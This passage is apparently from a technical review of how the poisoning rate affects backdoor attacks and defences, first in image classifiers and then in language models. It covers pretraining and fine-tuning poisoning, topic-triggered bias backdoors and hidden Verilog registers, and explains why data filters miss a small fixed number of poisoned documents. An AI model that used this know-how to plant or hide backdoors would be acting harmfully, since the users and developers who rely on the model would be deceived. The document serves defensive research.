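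The studies' agreement on spectral signatures makes sense because the method fails once poison makes up at least half of a class. It also lost more clean accuracy at higher poisoning rates, although the poisoning itself caused some of that loss.

The share alone does not determine whether fine-tuning works. If it did, NAD should do about as well at 1% on CIFAR-100 as at 10% on CIFAR-10, where BackdoorBench found a sharp drop in ASR. But NAD's average ASR on CIFAR-100 was highest at 1%. Narcissus inflates that average, and the networks and attacks also differed, so the comparison can't rule out an effect of the share.

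ImageNet-1K is a stronger counterexample, at least for one filter. With 1,000 classes, poisoned samples make up 83% of an average target class at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, and 99.5% at a rate of 20%. Metasift still kept the ASR between 0.1% and 1.4% at all four rates, with a clean accuracy of about 71%. A method that selects clean training data can therefore succeed even when almost everything under the target label is poison. With default settings, Metasift produced nearly useless networks on CIFAR-100, so the dataset mattered more than the poisoning rate.

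Most of the other ImageNet results provide little evidence about the effect of poisoning rates. After NAD, clean accuracy was 0.1% at every rate, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. The ASR was 50% with no attack and between 43% and 50% with one. A network that predicts the same class for every image has an ASR of 100% if that class is the target and 0% otherwise, so an average of 42.9% is what one would get if three out of seven networks always predicted the target class. NAD had therefore probably destroyed the networks' ability to classify images, and the ASR reflects only which class each network always predicted. ABL's ASR rose from 0% at a 1% poisoning rate to 100% at 20%, but clean accuracy was also 0.1%, so this rise is not good evidence that heavier poisoning defeats ABL.

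On handwritten digits, which, like CIFAR-10, have ten classes, Abad and colleagues found that PDB, CBD and I-BAU often stopped attacks at poisoning rates of up to 5% but allowed a higher ASR at 20%. The highest rate in BackdoorBench was 10%, so its results could not show whether defences become less effective at 20%.

### BackdoorBench's three examples

For three defences, Wu and colleagues looked inside the networks to explain why some attacks become easier to stop. Their examples, which first appeared in the benchmark's 2022 paper, each compare poisoning rates of 5% and 10%.

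| Defence | Attack | Measurement | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Label-consistent | Clean defence images classified correctly before fine-tuning | 99% | 92% |
| ABL | Label-consistent | Poisoned images among the 500 isolated | 0 | 500 |
| ANP | SIG | Neurons pruned | 328 | 466 |

Some researchers argue that heavier poisoning magnifies the difference between poisoned and clean examples, which a defender can exploit. They add that a heavily poisoned network fits clean images less well, so fine-tuning on clean data changes its weights more.

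However, all three examples use clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10. At a 5% poisoning rate, half of the target class carries the trigger. At 10%, the whole class carries it, so the network never trains on an ordinary image with the target label. The learning problem therefore changes along with the rate. Wu and colleagues do not discuss this, and the reasoning below is an inference from their figures.

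If the fall from 99% to 92% comes mostly from errors on clean airplanes, fine-tuning has to teach the network a class it has never seen without the trigger, which requires large changes to its weights. A dirty-label attack at the same rate leaves all 5,000 genuine airplanes in the training set, so it may not produce the same errors.

The ABL result is even more likely to depend on this limit. At 10%, every training image labelled "airplane" is poisoned, so ABL gets a perfect score if airplanes are the class with the lowest loss. They may well be, since they all share a simple cue. At 5%, 500 training images picked at random would include about 25 poisoned ones, so finding none is worse than chance. The label-consistent attack makes the natural features of its images harder to recognise, and the network can learn the label from the 2,500 undamaged airplanes instead. The poisoned images would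 then have an unusually high loss, whereas ABL assumes their loss is unusually low.

The number of neurons ANP removes is weak evidence that a backdoor has become easier to find. Wu and colleagues report using a fixed mask threshold of 0.2 in the 2022 paper, but they say in the supplement that the number of pruned neurons depends on how much clean accuracy ANP may lose. Under the second rule, the count could rise for a reason unrelated to the backdoor. If the network already misclassifies most clean airplanes, removing neurons that help recognise them barely lowers measured accuracy, so pruning can continue longer.

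The explanations for ANP and CLP are also in tension. Wu and colleagues propose that high poisoning rates involve more neurons in the backdoor, which makes it harder for CLP to remove, and also make the backdoor easier for ANP to identify. Both could be true because the methods choose neurons differently, but then the number of pruned neurons cannot establish which effect is stronger.

The limit on clean-label attacks could explain the size of BackdoorBench's three contrasts, but not the whole pattern. Min and colleagues found that fine-tuning failed at low poisoning rates and worked at 10% against BadNets, Blended and SSBA, none of which poisons genuine members of the target class. Li and colleagues found that training loss on BadNets images fell faster at each higher rate, and ANP did worse against BadNets as the rate fell. These results support the claim that heavier poisoning can make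 some defences work better. They do not support a particular change between 5% and 10%, and BackdoorBench's three examples are poor evidence of what would cause one.

The clearest test would use the label-consistent attack at 8%, 9% and 10%, which would leave a fifth, a tenth and none of the target class free of the trigger, respectively. A gradual change in ABL's isolation and in the fit to clean images would favour Wu and colleagues' explanation. A sudden change at 10% would suggest that the loss of the last clean examples was the cause. Repeating the measurements with a dirty-label attack would help to distinguish the two explanations further.

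Clean-label attacks also vary greatly in strength between studies at low rates. Zhu and colleagues, who tested decoy shortcuts, found an undefended ASR of 48% for SIG and 1.8% for the label-consistent attack when a tenth of the target class carried the trigger, a poisoning rate of 1% on CIFAR-10. Min and colleagues measured 93% and 99% at the same rate. A defence that seems to work against a clean-label attack at 1% may therefore have faced anything from an almost ineffective attack to a nearly perfect one, depending on the study.

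### Where each family fails

The next table combines these comparisons with the experiments on individual defences. The rates are approximate and apply to CIFAR-10 unless stated otherwise. Many of the tests at the lowest rates used only BadNets, which works with very few poisoned images, so the boundaries could differ for subtler triggers.

A defence that performs consistently across the poisoning rates tested may not do so outside that range. For example, *Mellivora Capensis* reports an attack success rate of zero against seven attacks at poisoning rates of 10%, 15% and 20%. This is good evidence that its training procedure withstands heavy poisoning, but it doesn't show how well the procedure would work at 0.5%.

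| Defence family | Where it fails | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Filters that examine one class at a time (spectral signatures, activation clustering) | Mainly at high rates, from about 5%, and at lower rates on datasets with more classes. They can also fail near 0.1%. | At high rates, the poison exceeds the removal quota or outnumbers the clean images in its class. At very low rates, it adds too little variation to stand out. |
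| Outlier detection by nearest neighbours (SLOF, DAO) | At 10% on image–caption data, with the default number of neighbours | Poisoned images become one another's nearest neighbours. |
| Isolation and unlearning (ABL) | Below 1%, and at about 50% and above for several triggers | With a fixed quota, most isolated images are clean at very low rates, while at high rates most of the poison stays in the training data and counteracts the unlearning. |
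| A second, defensive backdoor (NAB) | At 5% and above if the detector flags only 1% of the data | Too few stamped examples teach the network to override the trigger. |
| Pruning guided by clean images (ANP, RNP, MNP) | At 1% and below, often through a large loss of clean accuracy | Backdoor neurons are harder to tell from useful ones, and some may serve both purposes. |
| Pruning from the weights alone (CLP) | At high rates in BackdoorBench | Unclear. The backdoor may occupy more neurons, or the attacks may simply be stronger. |
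| Ordinary fine-tuning and distillation (NAD) | At low and middle rates, often below 10% | Clean images barely change the response to the trigger. A larger clean set or a higher learning rate can help. |
| Modified fine-tuning (FT-SAM, FST) | FT-SAM fails at 1% and below against several attacks. FST works at all tested rates, but its backdoors often return more strongly after retraining at higher rates. | FT-SAM may change the features too little. FST suppresses the backdoor without erasing it. |
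| Detectors that test each class for a backdoor (Neural Cleanse, MM-BD) | At 0.1% to 5%, depending on the trigger. A small fixed patch is often detectable even at 0.1%. | With fewer poisoned examples, the target class stands out less from the others. |

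## Poisoning rate and backdoor removal in language models

Almost all the evidence so far comes from image classifiers, where the attacker wants one particular label. In a language model that writes text, the attacker chooses a behaviour instead of a target class, such as producing gibberish, complying with harmful requests or disparaging a politician. The defender can't sort the training data by label, so spectral signatures and activation clustering don't apply in their original form. Methods like Neural Cleanse also have no short list of classes to test one by one. The attack success rate (ASR) is harder to measure too, because it depends on judging whether a free-form answer shows the attacker's behaviour. Researchers often use another language model to judge this.

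A trigger can be a rare word, a sentence, a writing style or a topic. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, trained models to refuse harmless questions about preventing self-harm or overdoses, and to label any text about AI as negative. They poisoned examples that were already about those topics, so there was no inserted string for a filter to find. Across these tasks and a third with a formatting trigger, the ASR was 82% to 100% at poisoning rates of 2% to 10%. It stayed above 90% when a language model rewrote the poisoned examples and a filter then removed rewrites that were too close to the originals. That filter is meant to catch copied test questions, so its failure is only weak evidence about filters built to find backdoors.

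Attackers can poison different stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from the web, which many people can edit. Instruction tuning uses a much smaller set of requests with example answers. Preference tuning uses pairs of answers with one marked as better, and an attacker can mark the harmful answer as the better one. The same number of poisoned examples produces a far higher poisoning rate in the later stages than in pretraining.

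### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

Earlier work on pretraining usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters more, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so larger models saw more clean text. They also trained the two smallest models on half and twice that amount.

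The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. Each document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens. They wanted the model to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. They measured this by perplexity, which is high when text is improbable, and counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. They trained 72 models, using three random seeds for each setting.

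One hundred poisoned documents were not enough to implant the backdoor, but 250 worked at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The next table converts this to a poisoning rate, using the study's average of 1,680 tokens per poisoned document. The last column gives the number of documents an attacker would need to poison 0.1% of the tokens.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
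|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

A fixed number of poisoned documents is enough for the attack to succeed. If success depended on the poisoning rate, attacking the largest model would take about 22 times as many documents as attacking the smallest. A larger dataset lowers the rate without increasing the number of documents needed, and it gives the attacker more web pages to tamper with.

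Model size and dataset size mostly grew together in this experiment, and larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution. The runs with half and twice the usual data help separate the effects of model size and dataset size, because they vary the amount of clean text fourfold without changing the model. The attack worked about equally well in all of them. Souly and colleagues also resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. At poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, the ASR depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Each poisoned example was less effective when a batch contained more of them, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

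Fine-tuning gave a similar result. When they taught GPT-3.5-turbo the language switch, the ASR passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole set had 1,000 examples or 100,000. The rate was therefore 5% to 9% in the smallest set and under 0.1% in the largest. They fitted these results with

$$\text{ASR}=\Big(\frac{2}{n}\Big)^{0.9^{\beta}},$$

where n is the number of fine-tuning examples and β the number of poisoned ones. Solving for the β that gives an ASR of A yields

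$$\beta=\frac{\ln\ln(n/2)-\ln\ln(1/A)}{\ln(1/0.9)} .$$

In the fitted equation, dataset size appears only as the logarithm of a logarithm. To reach an attack success rate (ASR) of 80%, an attacker needs about a sixth more poisoned examples when the dataset is 100 times larger, which is why the paper's title includes "near-constant". Souly and colleagues warn that other equations could fit the same data.

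### What sets the number

The number of poisoned examples an attack needs depends on the training procedure. With 1,000 fine-tuning examples, dividing GPT-3.5-turbo's learning rate by 16 raised the number needed for an ASR of 80% from 20 to 90. Limiting how much training can adjust a model can also serve as a defence, as Zhu, Qin and colleagues showed for text classifiers in *Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models*. On film reviews with a word trigger, this reduced the ASR from 97% to 8% and accuracy from 94.5% to 93.7%. Training for fewer epochs or at a lower learning rate usually helped too. They found that a pretrained model learns the main task first and the trigger later, the reverse of what Li, Koren and colleagues saw in image networks trained from scratch.

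In *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, Kim and Lee (2026) poisoned 10% of 52,000 instructions with a rare-word trigger, but Qwen3-8B followed the trigger only 13% of the time. That is about 5,200 poisoned examples, compared with the 50 to 90 that worked on GPT-3.5-turbo. Their learning rate was a tenth of the one Souly and colleagues used on an open model of the same size, which may explain part of the gap, though the models and target behaviours also differed. An attacker therefore can't assume that a count of 250, found for one attack under one training procedure, will carry over to another.

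The pretraining result also comes from training sets of at most 260 billion tokens, whereas Kim and Lee put Qwen3-8B's at about 36 trillion. The backdoors triggered simple behaviours (gibberish or a change of language), and Souly and colleagues leave open whether complex ones, such as harmful actions by an AI agent, need more poisoned data.

### Filters that a fixed count defeats

Any filter that needs the poison to make up a noticeable share of the data fails at a poisoning rate of 0.00016%. If a defender applied spectral signatures to the whole pretraining set as if it were one class, the variance from the poison would match an ordinary variance of σ² only if the average poisoned and clean documents were about 790σ apart. For the 600-million-parameter model, the required gap would be about 170σ, so the same 250 documents become harder to find as the dataset grows.

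Anti-Backdoor Learning's 1% quota would isolate 2.6 billion tokens from the largest training set, of which at most 420,000 could be poisoned.

A filter that judges each document separately doesn't have this problem. Deleting the most suspicious 1% of a web corpus does little harm, and it removes all the poison if the poisoned documents rank near the top. Outlier scores identified poisoned image–caption pairs almost perfectly at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, the lowest tested. A filter for improbable text would probably also catch documents that end in hundreds of random tokens, but biased articles written in normal prose would be much harder to detect. Souly and colleagues did not filter their data and recommend this as future work.

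Checking the flagged documents by hand is less practical. If clean documents were as long on average as poisoned ones, the largest training set would contain about 155 million clean documents. A detector that wrongly flagged one in a thousand of these would produce about 155,000 false alarms and find at most 250 poisoned documents.

### Later training on clean data

If poison gets past the filter, later training may still weaken the backdoor. In the Pythia experiments, further pretraining on clean text slowly lowered the ASR, and the speed depended on how the poison had been mixed in. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the start of fine-tuning for Llama 3.1 8B, the ASR was close to zero after 100,000 clean examples, regardless of how much poison the model had been trained on.

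They also simulated safety training by fine-tuning the language-switching models on German questions with English answers. For the GPT-3.5-turbo models, which had been trained on 90 or 180 poisoned examples out of 10,000, about 100 corrective examples brought the attack success rate below 30%, though not to zero. For Pythia, the rate fell almost to zero.

This looks much better than the results for image models, where fine-tuning on clean data often failed at low poisoning rates. A likely reason is that the corrective examples directly oppose the attacker's behaviour. A model that answers a German question in German makes a large error on such an example, so its weights change a lot. But the defender has to know which behaviour to train against. That is realistic for compliance with harmful requests, which safety training already targets, but much less realistic for a hidden bias for or against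 one company.

The experiments did not put the 13-billion-parameter models through realistic safety training. Souly and colleagues cite earlier studies with mixed results. In one, backdoors from pretraining that made the model produce gibberish survived later tuning, while those that made it comply with harmful requests mostly did not. In another, backdoors planted by fine-tuning were more persistent in larger models.

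### Removal when the attacker builds the model

A malicious model builder has no reason to keep the poisoning rate low. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of attacker in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, poisoning 5%, 33%, 50% or 100% of the data used to fine-tune Llama 2 7B. The backdoors were meant to make the model positive or negative about abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI. Another language model scored the negativity of each answer from 0 to 1, and the clean model's score was 0.13. Because this score was already so low, attempts to induce positive bias barely changed it, and the results for negative bias are more informative.

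Three of the attacks use the topic as the trigger. Virtual prompt injection (VPI) uses GPT-4 to answer questions about the topic under an instruction such as "describe this politician negatively", then trains the model on the answers without the instruction. The other two use the Llama model's own answers, either in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. CBA and EmbedX use particular words as triggers. CBA requires several words in different parts of the prompt, and EmbedX adjusts the model's internal representation of the trigger words.

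Das and colleagues tested two defences that work in different ways. One of them, CROW, fine-tunes the suspect model to keep its activations changing consistently from one layer to the next, because they tend to do so on clean inputs but fluctuate on triggered ones. CROW does not require knowing the trigger.

CleanGen does not change the suspect model's weights, but checks each token during generation. If the suspect model gives a token a far higher probability than a reference model that the defender trusts, CleanGen replaces the token with the reference model's output.

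The next table gives the average negativity score over the three topics and two ways of writing the poisoned answers. A successful defence should bring the score back to 0.13.

| Attack | No defence, 5% | No defence, 100% | CROW, 5% | CROW, 100% | CleanGen, 5% | CleanGen, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPI | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| SFT | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
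| DPO | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| CBA | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| EmbedX | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

CROW became less effective against VPI as the poisoning rate rose. At 5% it removed about a third of the added negativity, and at 100% the model was more negative after the defence than before it. The score without the defence hardly changed, so a stronger attack can't explain the trend. This trend appears only for VPI. SFT planted almost no bias at 5% and a strong one at 100%, and CROW removed it completely. Both attacks use a topic as the trigger, so the type of trigger can't be the reason. One difference is that VPI trains on GPT-4's answers, but the experiment does not show whether that matters.

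CROW also greatly reduced accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The VPI models scored 46% before the defence. After it, they scored 37% at a 5% poisoning rate and 35% at 100%. Guessing gives 25%, so they lost around half of their advantage over chance. The SFT models fell to 32% at both rates. The comparison is with a clean model that had not been through CROW, so CROW might cause part of this loss even in models without a backdoor.

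CleanGen kept MMLU scores between 44% and 48% and left almost no added bias at either poisoning rate. It requires a reference model in memory alongside the model being defended. The test favoured CleanGen because the reference was the clean Llama model from which the attacker had started, and a defender who has that model could use it instead. The results don't show whether CleanGen also works with a weaker reference or one from a different developer, which would make it more useful.

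Das and colleagues contrast their finding that most attacks grew stronger at higher poisoning rates with earlier evidence from Souly and colleagues that effectiveness levels off. The two results are compatible. As Das and colleagues suggest, a higher rate may have strengthened the attacks by putting more poisoned examples in the training set, so their experiment does not separate the effect of the rate from the effect of the number of poisoned examples.

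### Consensus decoding for hardware code

*Semantic Consensus Decoding* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares the same model on two versions of the prompt, whereas CleanGen compares two models on the same prompt. The attacker wants the model to add a hidden register that copies the circuit's input when it writes Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. The register doesn't change what the circuit does, so the code still passes its tests. No one can patch the flaw once the chip is made.

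The method assumes that the trigger sits in wording that doesn't affect the circuit's function, such as "security" in "provide a security Verilog module". A small language model first reduces the request to its functional requirements. At each step, the code model then computes scores for the next token twice, from the full request (ℓ_full) and from the reduced one (ℓ_key), and combines them:

$$\ell=\ell_{\text{key}}+e^{-\beta D}\,(\ell_{\text{full}}-\ell_{\text{key}}),\qquad D=\sqrt{\frac1V\sum_{i=1}^{V}(\ell_{\text{full},i}-\ell_{\text{key},i})^2} .$$

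V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and β is here a setting of the defence, 1.5 by default. The full request determines the output when the two sets of scores nearly agree and D is small, and the reduced request determines it when they differ a lot.

The paper also claims an upper limit on the effect of any attack, but this limit holds only for triggers that change scores across much of the vocabulary. If the trigger shifts the scores by Δ and D is about equal to Δ, the remaining shift is Δe^(−βΔ), which can't exceed 1/(βe), or about 0.25. D is an average over the whole vocabulary, though, so if a trigger raised one token's score by 10 in a vocabulary of 32,000, D would be only 0.06 and about 9.2 of the shift would remain. The case for the method therefore rests on its measured results.

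Those results are good. The next table gives the average ASR over three attacks on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, in per cent.

| Poisoning rate | No defence | Consensus decoding |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45.5 | 1.5 |
| 5% | 92.1 | 3.4 |
| 10% | 97.0 | 4.7 |

The attack success rate (ASR) after the defence triples from the lowest poisoning rate to the highest, mostly because the attack itself is stronger. The defence leaves 3.3% of the original ASR at the lowest rate and 4.8% at the highest. At a 10% poisoning rate, the defended model wrote correct code for 43.8% of the tasks, compared with 41.7% for a model trained on clean data. These results come from one model on one benchmark of 156 tasks.

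An attacker who knew about the defence could hide the trigger in a functional requirement, such as a request to handle one particular input value, and the defence's first step might then keep it. Yang and colleagues also tested discarding the whole description and using only the list of inputs and outputs. This reduced the attack success rate to zero, but the share of correct code fell from 45.9% to 17.1%.

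### Defensive poisoning

Kim and Lee's MB-Defense acts during training and resembles the non-adversarial backdoor for image models. The defender adds four triggers of their own to the instruction data, placing each in 1% of the examples and pairing it with a string of random words. The method relies on the model representing the attacker's trigger and the defender's triggers in a similar way. There is some evidence that it does, since the attacker's trigger sometimes produced the defender's random words.

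The defender then fine-tunes the model on 128 clean examples x with answers y, together with versions x_d that contain a defensive trigger. If π(y | x_d) is the probability of the clean answer and π(y_d | x_d) that of the random words, the loss is

$$L=\text{CE}(x,y)-\lambda\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x_d)}{\pi(y_d\mid x_d)}\right),$$

where CE is the usual training loss and σ the logistic function. The second term teaches the model to ignore the defender's triggers, and the attacker's trigger should stop working with them.

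The attacks poisoned 20% of the data and made the model abusive or unhelpful. On Llama 2 7B, the defence used 128 examples and reduced the attack success rate from between 84% and 96% to less than 4% for all four types of trigger. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples left the rate above 80% for three of the four.

Kim and Lee report the undefended attack success rate (ASR) at poisoning rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, but test the defence only at 20%. The defence is sensitive to how much poison the defender adds. When each defensive trigger appeared in 0.1% of the data instead of 1%, an attack that used sentence structure as its trigger still had an ASR of 83%. With six defensive triggers instead of four, the defence failed on a smaller model, perhaps because the model had learned to react to anything unusual. If the defender must add more poison as the attacker does, the method could fail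 at higher attack rates. Testing the defence at several poisoning rates would settle this.

### The rate and defences applied at inference

CleanGen and consensus decoding act while the model generates text, and both gave fairly stable results across poisoning rates. Neither has to find the poison in the training data or locate the backdoor in the weights. The more a backdoor changes the model's output, the more that output differs from the one it is compared with, and the easier the backdoor is to suppress.

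Unlike Scale-Up and BadExpert, the two text defences compare the suspect output with one that the trigger should not affect. The poisoning rate matters little as long as that comparison output is clean. Acting at inference is probably not what makes the text defences stable, because Scale-Up and BadExpert also work at that stage, yet the ASR they left in Abad and colleagues' image tests rose with the poisoning rate.

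The evidence covers poisoning rates of 1% to 10% for consensus decoding and 5% to 100% for CleanGen, all with poison added during fine-tuning. Poisoned pretraining data could be harder for CleanGen to handle. If 250 documents on the public web are enough to implant a backdoor, the reference model may have trained on the same documents and learned the same backdoor. Both models would then produce the attacker's output, so CleanGen would not replace it.
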